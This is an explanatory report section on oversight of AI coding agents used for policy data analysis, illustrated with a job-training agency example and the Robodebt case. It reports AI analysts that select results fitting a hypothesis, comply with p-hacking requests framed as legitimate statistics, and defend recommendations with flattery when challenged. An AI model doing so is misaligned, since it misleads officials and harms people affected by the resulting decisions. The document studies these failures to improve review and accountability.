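Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, put the same immigration question to newer models and got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with no stated belief, and 20 times each with an instruction describing the analyst as convinced that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The belief changed some of the methods the AI analysts used, but for both systems the average effect was −0.008 standard deviations without the belief and −0.007 with it. Slightly more reports supported the hypothesis when the belief was stated (5 of 20 instead of 2 for Claude Code, and 4 instead of 3 for Codex), but chance could easily explain increases of that size.

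Alizadeh and colleagues also tried an instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 reports, compared with 2 of 20 without the instruction. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. The researchers attribute Claude Code's reversal to missing decision rules. Without the instruction, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. With it, only 8 did. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule then found support, but the figures imply that at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did too, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer who compared only the estimates would have noticed almost no change, even though the conclusions would have given a director the opposite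 advice.

The ten rounds in the experiment by Miao and colleagues are the most likely reason beliefs mattered so much there and so little in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. In the first round, the opposing groups had nearly identical results, which is close to what Alizadeh and colleagues found. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each AI analyst looked at its results, received a reminder of its perspective and decided what to try next. Choosing a single final result widened the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues gave no such reminders and averaged all the estimates in a run, so selection among them would not show up in the average.

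The experiments also differed in what they compared. One compared two opposing beliefs, while the other compared a single belief with none, so the same underlying tendency would look smaller in the second. The type of model probably matters less, since Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they used Codex with GPT-5.4. They also saw similar gaps when they specified in advance which quantity to estimate. But neither experiment varied the number of rounds or the reminders, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, ordinary office habits are a risk. An official who sends the analysis back whenever the answer disappoints, and mentions each time what the programme is supposed to achieve, nearly recreates the ten rounds.

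### Requests that sound legitimate

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested how two AI coding agents responded to direct pressure in 640 sessions. The agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused outright requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but they complied when a request presented a search for such results as legitimate statistical work. The estimates were more inflated where the research design left more choices open. Refusals therefore stop a user who openly asks for a false result, but they help less when the user sincerely thinks the search is good practice, because then neither the user nor the AI analyst objects.

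The wording of a request can also distort the report when the analysis is already finished. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of invented results, with four instructions, and collected 480 responses. When the summary showed a real effect and the model was told to be brutally critical, 97% of the responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect. When the study was too small to settle anything and the model was asked for signs of significance, every response misstated the result, but usually by denying an effect more confidently than the data allowed. Another language model judged the responses by a fairly strict standard, so these percentages may be somewhat high.

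None of the 120 responses about a confounded result misstated it, but the summaries included a check, which the result had failed. This gives the employment agency limited reassurance, because the AI report that gave 23 points contained no such check. The agency's director should also be careful about asking for a harsh second opinion, since a model told to find fault may lead the agency to drop a programme that works.

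### The m-value

If many analyses are defensible, a reader needs to know how the reported one compares with the others. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), the share of plausible analyses of the same data and question that would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported.

Suppose the agency's AI report gives the effect as 11 points. The audit office commissions 200 plausible analyses of the same records, and 6 of them give an effect of 11 points or more. The one-sided m-value, which suits a claim whose direction was fixed in advance, is 6/200 = 0.03. By default, Miao and colleagues double the smaller tail, as researchers do for a two-sided p-value, which would give 0.06. If the 200 analyses are independent, the margin of error for the one-sided figure runs from about 0.01 to 0.06. Analyses from the same run tend to resemble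 each other, so the true margin is wider.

A p-value holds the analysis fixed. It gives the probability that chance in the data would produce a result at least this extreme if training had no effect. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. The 11 points could have a p-value below 0.001 and still come from the top 3% of plausible analyses. In symbols, with D for the data and M for the analysis, the variance of an estimate has two parts:

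Var(estimate) = E_M[Var_D(estimate | M)] + Var_M[E_D(estimate | M)]

The first part is the uncertainty from the data, averaged over analyses. Ordinary standard errors measure only this part. The second part is the variation between analyses, which can be larger. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the AI analysts' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis.

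Miao and colleagues built that range from 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review, for about $100 in total. They then compared it with 897 specifications by human researchers. If the human results had been typical of the set, 5% of them would have had a two-sided m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant human results it was 40%. They see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

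It may also mean that the AI analysts tried too few methods. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the AI analysts never used. Gao and Xiao modelled their pilot study on one in which 58% of human teams took a particular approach. None of the pilot's 150 AI analysts took it, although the wording of the task may have discouraged them. A human result can look extreme simply because AI analysts rarely use the method that produced it.

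Someone also has to decide which analyses count as plausible. In this method, a language model writes the beliefs that the AI analysts receive, the analysts propose specifications, and an AI reviewer removes those with serious errors. Each step can change the m-value. Suppose 50 of the audit office's 200 analyses counted only lasting jobs, including all 6 of the high estimates. If the agency had decided beforehand that only lasting jobs mattered, the right comparison would be 6 of 50, or 0.12, and the 11 points would look less unusual.

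A less honest change is also possible. Suppose a quarter of the trainees dropped out, most of them without finding work, and counting only those who finished raises the estimate to 13 points. Adding 40 analyses of this kind would make the count 46 of 240 and the m-value 0.19. A statistician would object that these analyses do not belong in the set, because people who finish a course are probably more motivated than those who leave. But readers could not detect the padding from the m-value alone. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most analyses of this type never justify the alternatives they include.

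A typical result can also be wrong. If nearly all of the 200 analyses left out work history, most estimates would be near 23 points. A report of 23 would then have an unremarkable m-value, and the sounder estimate of 5 would look extreme. This could easily happen, given how often GPT-5.3 left out necessary controls in the tests described earlier.

### Listing the choices before estimating

Gao and Xiao designed a procedure that settles which analyses are acceptable before anyone sees their results. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports the whole range of results. Their version, agentic multiverse analysis, has AI agents do this for a published paper, using its data and code:

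1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate, and nothing else starts until it succeeds.
2. A second agent lists the analytical choices and the options for each.
3. A third agent grades every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has a theoretical justification, is statistically sound and does not duplicate another. This agent also fixes the method for testing significance.
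4. A fourth agent writes a program that runs the combinations of the most important choices, usually 100 to 250 of them.
5. A fifth agent checks the program and can block the results until the fourth has corrected it.
6. Two further agents compare the decisive choices with what the paper says about them, and write the report.

A person checks the set-up at the start, including which estimate counts as the paper's main one. Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal, whose identities they keep confidential. It produced 1,755 estimates and cost between $28 and $96 per paper. It reproduced all ten main estimates, so the papers' own calculations were not the problem. The results for six of the papers show how much robustness varied:

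| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant | Choice or check that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether to treat units in the same area as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as a comparison |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
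| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| J | 93% | 47% | A placebo test on a period before the outcome |

The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its statistical significance. All 216 specifications for Paper A gave a positive effect, which strongly supports its conclusion, although the typical estimate without the questionable controls was about half the published size. Paper C studied a policy that applied to whole areas but calculated its uncertainty as if the policy had applied to smaller units separately. This is the same mistake as treating trainees from one class as independent cases, on a larger scale. Correcting it raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150 but left the estimate largely unchanged.

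The share of significant results can understate the support for a finding. A real effect in a small dataset will often miss the 5% level, and closely related specifications each count in full. The share can also overstate the support. Nearly half of the specifications for Paper J gave a significant result in the published direction, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before a real one was possible. The ten papers cannot be used to estimate how common fragile results are in the journal, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of them at random.

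The papers discussed most of the decisive choices briefly or not at all. Five of the ten papers included an explicit assurance about a particular choice that the paper's own data did not support. Where a paper explained an important choice, the analysis often supported it. An agency that buys an AI analysis could therefore pay most attention to the choices that the report discusses least.

The result still depends on which model grades the options. When Gao and Xiao repeated the procedure with a model from another company, the two models agreed on 66% of the options they had both listed and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, the second model chose a different significance test, and the share of specifications that supported the paper rose from 0 to 38%. For Paper I, it never proposed a control for existing trends, and the share rose from 10% to 46%. The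 written grades do let a critic find and challenge a disputed decision, which is harder with an m-value calculated from whatever AI analysts happened to try.

Neither method shows a manager how to act on a wide range of estimates. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, puts the difficulty this way: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" For the agency, part of the answer is that 5 and 11 points are effects on two different outcomes, getting any job and getting a lasting job. Further analysis cannot determine which outcome the programme is for, so the director has to decide that, preferably before seeing either figure.

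### What a final report cannot show

Suppose an official at the agency wants the programme to grow. If 3% of plausible analyses give 11 points or more, the chance that at least one of 23 independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.97^23, or about 50%. With 100 analyses, the chance is about 95%. Running that many would cost less than two dollars at the price Miao and colleagues paid. The official forwards the one that clears the threshold. A reviewer would probably approve it, because its figures are accurate and its method is respectable.

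Another official might have chosen one analysis in advance, run it once and got 11 points. The two reports could be identical word for word, but the second official's would be much better evidence. Sharing the code would not reveal the difference, because it would not show analyses that somebody ran and left out. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each AI analyst handed over a working script that reproduced its chosen result and none of the others. Code may still reveal what Balaji and colleagues call silent decisions, which are choices that appear in the code but not in the written report.

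Selection of this kind can happen without bad faith. An AI analyst can try 100 specifications in response to a single request and report one, and the official who made the request may never learn of the rest. An official may also stop asking for revisions once the answer looks right, without thinking of this as a search. This makes blame hard to assign, because a director who receives one competent report has no particular reason to suspect that others exist, and the official who forwarded it may believe it was the only one.

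If the audit office questions only the report, it will examine the part of the process least likely to be wrong. It also needs to ask how many analyses there were, who requested them, how the requests were worded, and who picked the one that reached the director. The agency can answer only if it kept records during the work. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data.

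The audit office could also commission its own set of analyses, for roughly the $100 that the immigration comparison cost, and check whether 11 points is a typical result. If it is not, the director will have to explain why the agency relied on that figure. It would be a good answer that the agency wanted people in lasting jobs, provided someone there had written that down before the analysis began.

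## Assigning responsibility inside an organization

The audit office can summon the agency's director to explain the 11 points, but the director may know the least about where the figure came from. An employee wrote the request, the AI analyst chose the method, and a colleague approved the report after reading it for ten minutes. The employee, the colleague and the director can each point, often truthfully, to something they did not do.

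### How responsibility gets lost

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argues that the two usual answers to it distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is at the top. The collective answer is to blame everyone, which at the agency would include a caseworker who had objected. Thompson prefers to judge individuals by whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

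Officials' excuses are based on the same criteria. The employee who forwarded the report might claim that the expansion would have gone ahead anyway. The director might claim not to have known about the other 99 analyses, which is a better excuse, but still a weak one if the director could have learned of them by asking a single question.

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly answer for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. The argument relies on the usual conditions for blame, which the Blog of the APA (2023) sums up as control and knowledge. An employee who gives the AI analyst a file and a question does not choose among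 the 288 specifications and cannot foresee which one it will use.

Good records would help with the problem of many hands, where responsible people exist and a forum could find them, but not with a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, where no one is responsible.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, including Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, along with the media coverage. Blame tended to fall on human operators who had limited control over what the system did. Elish compares their role to the crumple zone of a car, except that it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator instead of protecting the driver. A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, but it could happen at the employment agency. If the agency adds a human reviewer to reassure the public, and gives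 that reviewer ten minutes and no data, the reviewer will mostly be there to take the blame.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call conclusions that there are responsibility gaps "too quick" and attribute them to faulty method. Their later work distinguishes a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the 23-point case looks fragmented. The employee is responsible for asking a vague question, the reviewer for approving a comparison without asking how people got their places, and the director for acting on it. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it does little to help a job-seeker who lost a service and wants one person to explain why.

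Another reply to Matthias concerns the decision to delegate. His premise is true of single outputs but not of common types of error. Dog owners cannot predict whom their dog will bite, but they are responsible for keeping it on a lead because they know that dogs bite. Similarly, a director can be responsible for relying on an AI analyst without foreseeing which control variable it will leave out. Sawarni and colleagues found that AI analysts often leave out necessary controls, so an agency that uses one without checking the controls is taking a risk it could have known about.

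The reply has less force when a system fails in a way nobody had seen before, because there may be no one to blame. But accountability in Bovens's sense does not require blame. An organization can decide beforehand who will have to explain a failure and put it right, whether or not that person was at fault. Matthias's choice between giving up the machines and accepting the gap leaves out this third option, which Thompson later took up in *Designing Responsibility*.

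### Four rules for allotting responsibility

An organization could assign responsibility to whoever made the decision, to whoever controlled the analysis, to whoever could have caught the error most cheaply, or to the organization as a whole. The choice matters most when the rules pick different people, as they do for these three faults:

- Wrong design: the AI analyst ignores work history, although it is in the file, and reports 23 points instead of 5.
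- Selected result: an official who wants the programme to grow has the AI analyst run 100 analyses and forwards the one that gives 11 points.
- Another population: a sound analysis finds that training adds 12 points for people without recent work. The director opens 1,000 new places to people with recent work, for whom it adds only 2. The agency expects 120 extra people in jobs and gets about 20.

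| Who answers | Wrong design | Selected result | Another population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the decision | The director, who could have asked how people got their places | The director, who saw one competent report | The director, who made the mistake |
| Whoever controlled the analysis | Unclear, because the AI analyst chose the design | The official who picked the result | Nobody, because the analysis was sound |
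| Whoever could have caught it most cheaply | The employee, by showing the comparison to a caseworker | The official, by stating the number of analyses | Whoever planned the new places |
| The organization | The agency | The agency | The agency |

When the decision-maker is held responsible, everyone knows in advance who that is, and the director cannot pass the duty down to a junior colleague. The director also has a reason to ask questions. This approach works best when a sound result is applied to the wrong population, because the error is in the decision itself. It works badly for a selected result if the official who selected it escapes responsibility. If relying on the report counts as an excuse, the rule rewards directors who read as little as possible. But a rule that allows no excuses punishes a director who asked every sensible question and received false answers.

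Blaming whoever controlled the analysis fits ordinary ideas of fairness, and it identifies the right person when an official searches for a result. It is much less helpful when the analysis has the wrong design. The employee supplied a complete file, but the AI analyst left out work history. The developer influenced that choice but never saw the agency's records. One could argue that the employee had control because they could have told the AI analyst to adjust for work history, but this comes close to making the employee a crumple zone. If the AI analyst itself searches for a result after an innocent request, nobody at the agency controls the selection.

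Scholars of law and economics call the person who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost the cheapest cost avoider. Making that person responsible is meant to get future errors caught and has little to do with guilt. For the selected result, the official could have written "this is one of 100 analyses" in a few seconds, while a reviewer would have had to commission a new set of analyses to discover the same thing. The rule's weakness is that, with hindsight, an investigator can find someone who might easily have spotted any failure, and that person is often junior. The caseworkers who could have spotted the wrong design have no duty to look and no power to stop the expansion. The rule is therefore fair only if the organization gives the responsible person the task, the information and the authority beforehand.

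Holding the whole agency responsible is simplest for the people affected, because they do not need to find out who did what. It also suits failures that come from habits no single person created, such as sending analyses back until they give the desired answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the main dispute. Critics doubt that blaming a group for harm only a few members caused can be fair to the rest. Defenders reply that some serious harms are caused by many people or by the group itself, and that refusing to hold the group responsible makes those harms hard to prevent. In a public agency, however, taxpayers bear the cost, and the officials involved may notice no difference.

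The four rules conflict less than the table suggests, because being responsible can mean several things. In all three cases, the agency can owe a remedy and the director can owe an explanation, while blame depends on what each person controlled and knew. Each check should generally go to whoever can do it with the least effort. An organization gets into trouble when it uses one rule for everything, for instance when it pays compensation and considers the matter closed.

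### Named duties

The UK Senior Managers Regime is the best-known attempt to settle such questions in advance. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they answer for. The firm also keeps a map of these responsibilities so that regulators can see whether any area has no one in charge. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An earlier version of the law made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof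 to the regulators.

A case at the bank TSB resembles the agency's problem. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that TSB obtained proper assurance from its supplier that the supplier was ready. By the same standard, the agency's director would have to find out whether someone competent had examined the regression, but would not have to understand it personally.

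The regulators have punished few managers in this way. Managers may now be taking more care, or it may be hard to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, and the number of fines alone isn't enough to tell which. The regime also depends on a regulator with powers over individuals, and most public agencies and ordinary companies don't have one.

In the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, people inside an organization check one another. The first line does the work and manages its risks. At the agency, this line consists of the programme's managers and the employee who uses the AI analyst. The second line, such as an evaluation unit, provides expertise and challenges the first line's work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the governing body independently of management. These checks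 depend on the information that passes between the lines. An evaluation unit that receives only the final report will approve the selected result, as most reviewers did in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. People may also be less careful because they expect someone in another line to catch their mistakes.

Combining the two ideas, the agency could divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Who holds it | What that person has to do |
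|---|---|---|
| Commission | Head of the training programme | Write down the decision, the outcome, the people who would fill the places and the 10-point threshold before any analysis starts |
| Produce | The employee who uses the AI analyst | Supply the records, find out from caseworkers how people got places, and state how many analyses were run |
| Challenge | A statistician in the evaluation unit | Examine the design with access to the data and the log, and send the analysis back if it is not good enough |
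| Approve | The director, as decision owner | Check that the estimate fits the people who would fill the places, and record the reasons and any unresolved objections |
| Monitor | A performance manager outside the programme | Compare results for new trainees with a suitable comparison group, and report any shortfall to the director and internal audit |
| Correct | The deputy director | Pause enrolment if necessary, order a new analysis and inform the people affected |

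A small agency could let one person commission and approve, but the producer should never also be the challenger. The deputy is responsible for corrections because a director who approved the expansion has a reason to defend it. An AI system can do much of the work in the second and third rows, but a named employee must still answer for it. Banks divide model checking in more detail, and governments have their own rules for analytical roles.

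### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no modern AI, and the departments that ran it had lawyers, policy experts, senior managers and outside watchdogs. Between 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. It averaged the income in a person's tax records over a period to get a fortnightly figure, then compared that figure with what the person had reported (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The department issued a debt to anyone who could not explain a discrepancy.

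Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so her truthful reports of zero income look false. The method would work for someone with the same earnings all year, but Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the ANU, found in official data that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings.

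The Robodebt scheme used annual totals to infer people's past income. This was not a causal inference, but it went wrong in a familiar way, since the totals could be accurate and still not support the conclusion. The scheme also rested on a causal claim about what the measure would achieve. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one. The summary of the official inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), refers to the "unreality" of the projected savings.

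According to Beach, the judge who approved the latest settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

#### The warnings and who knew

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the department's policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, the responsible ministers received a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was necessary, and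 falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

According to Royal Commission passages that Beach quotes, officials at Social Services knew that averaging required new legislation but believed that Human Services had dropped the idea. By the Commission's account, Morrison knew that the plan still involved averaging and had learned from the briefing that this required legislation. If he had asked Social Services why the legal problem had disappeared, they would have discovered the misunderstanding. The Commission concluded that he was not entitled to rely on the proposal without asking, and that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

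The Commission also described pressure from above. Morrison had promised savings and presented himself as a "welfare cop", and senior officials knew what kind of proposal would be welcome. Repeated reminders may have had a similar effect on the AI analysts in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, but the departments' staff also had to consider their careers.

Later warnings came from people who had little power to stop the scheme. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about debts based on averaged income, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded. Also in 2017, a director at the tax office asked Human Services to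 "cease and desist" using its data until the department gave assurances about that use. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that the department insisted on continuing. A tribunal that heard appeals from benefit recipients rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued.

The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. The scheme ran for almost three more years. Taylor and the tax official could have stopped the error more easily than anyone else if their objections had influenced decisions.

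#### Consequences to date

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct on 97 occasions. It named two, the former heads of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell committed 12 breaches, including failing to ensure that the department obtained legal advice in 2017 and causing averaging to resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. The inquiry did not substantiate an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. Renée Leon committed 13, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Neither faced a sanction, because both had left. If they seek work with the public service within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked. The Commission recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for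 the four people still employed, one of whom retired before the sanction could take effect.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"* notes that it had at first declined to investigate. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Wilson had raised concerns about the "smoothing" of income before the scheme began, so an official who warns of a problem early can still mislead investigators later. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions are not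 admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that attacks the decision, quotes the deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, as saying she did not accept that Morrison should have realized the proposal was misleading. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that Morrison welcomed the findings and said ministers "must be able to rely on the accuracy" of their departments' advice.

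Two official bodies have disagreed on whether a decision-maker may trust a reassuring document. The difference is partly legal, because the anti-corruption body was looking for corrupt conduct, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. It also gathered further evidence from more than 40 witnesses. But if Morrison remembered the briefing, the Royal Commission has the better argument on whether he should have asked, because only weeks earlier he had signed a document that contradicted the proposal. Similarly, an agency director who reads in February that an estimate ignores work history, then receives the same estimate in March without the warning, ought to ask what changed.

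The government as a whole has paid the most. In 2020 it decided to reduce all debts based on averaging to zero, and a class action settlement of about A$112 million followed in 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents that supported claims of deliberate or reckless wrongdoing by officials. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement with up to A$475 million more in compensation. The judge noted that such wrongdoing is hard to prove against individual officials, but thought that making the government liable for their conduct would have been "smooth sailing". Because the parties settled, no trial tested the claims against the officials. The government has also accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The last compensation payments should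 reach people by the end of July 2028, more than 13 years after the lawyers' first warning.

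## What human and AI reviewers can catch

At the employment agency, a statistician challenges each analysis, the director approves it, and both sign. The audit office can see from the signatures whom to question, which is part of accountability as Bovens defines it. But the signatures are weak evidence that anyone checked the analysis, because the colleague who approved the 23-point report after ten minutes would have signed the same form after two days with the data.

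### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's signature is meaningful only if the reviewer could have refused to sign. That requires enough time, the competence to judge the design, information about how the AI analyst reached its result, the authority to withhold approval, and confidence that refusing will not be penalized. In the Robodebt scheme, Colleen Taylor had the competence and information but no authority, while the agency's colleague had the authority but lacked the time and data.

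People also differ in what information they can use. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) summarizes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. Analysts comfortable with code read it, while others preferred plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. The agency should therefore give its reviewer the code, a plain-language explanation and the original data.

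Extra work alone may deter a reviewer from refusing a report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The agency should expect many approvals if its reviewer can approve a report with one click but must write a three-page memo to refuse it.

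### Experiments on people who check AI work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Estimates of its size vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

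The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to mislead. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% understates the risk from wrong advice, because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments.

The 2025 review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Experts doing work close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none, so the bias in the mammogram result is probably near the upper end for professionals.

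The agency's reviewer faces a slightly different problem, because nothing in the finished work points to the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a requirement in the brief. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

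Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants' confidence was about equally high whether they caught or missed the defect, but they rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught it. A sign-off form should therefore be more useful if reviewers use it to record what they checked rather than whether they are satisfied.

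Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not necessarily help them find errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, and teams that could use ChatGPT as they liked found 0.74. Teams that had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or the code, found 0.23.

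The experiment took place in 2024, so the last figure is weak evidence about current models. The drop from 1.70 to 0.74 is more worrying, because those teams could still read everything themselves. They may have looked less closely once they had an assistant, but the experiment does not show why they found fewer errors.

Reviewers can also question the AI analyst directly. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, first with more figures and then with apologies and flattery. Newer models may drop their answers more easily, which would be no better if the original answer was right. The agency's reviewer will learn more by splitting the records by work history than by asking the AI analyst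 whether 23 points is correct.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. They are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can answer any doubt about a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This can make the tool seem more legitimate than it is and leave the official to take the blame for the vendor and the agency's leaders, a role Elish calls a crumple zone. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

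Some evidence on human oversight is more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (sample size 4,681) that gave child protection workers algorithmic support in deciding which cases to investigate. Child injury admissions fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and simulations suggested that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that they often override algorithmic advice.

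Neither finding fully addresses Green's argument. The child protection trial compared workers with and without a useful tool, so it could not show whether workers would notice a bad one. Overriding an algorithm's advice also does not necessarily correct it. One sentencing study in the review found that race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, which may reflect bias by the judges.

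Even a reviewer who misses most errors stops some of them, so weak oversight is a reason to add other safeguards, not to remove the reviewer. Green's argument also applies less to an occasional report on a whole programme than to a stream of individual cases. In 2025, Green cited overseers' tight schedules and large caseloads, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*. An agency that makes one expansion decision a year can spend several days on review. It loses that advantage if it commissions hundreds of reports because AI analysis is cheap.

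### How many wrong reports get through

Suppose the agency receives 100 AI-written reports, of which 20 are seriously wrong. The reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then the number of reports rises, the reviewer has less time for each, and the share of wrong reports rejected falls to 30%. For every 100 reports, the results are:

| | With enough time | Overloaded |
|---|---|---|
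| Wrong reports rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Sound reports rejected | 8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Reports approved | 80 | 86 |
| Wrong reports among those approved | 8 (10%) | 14 (16%) |

In general, if a share p of reports is wrong and the reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong ones and f of the sound ones, the share of approved reports that are wrong is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

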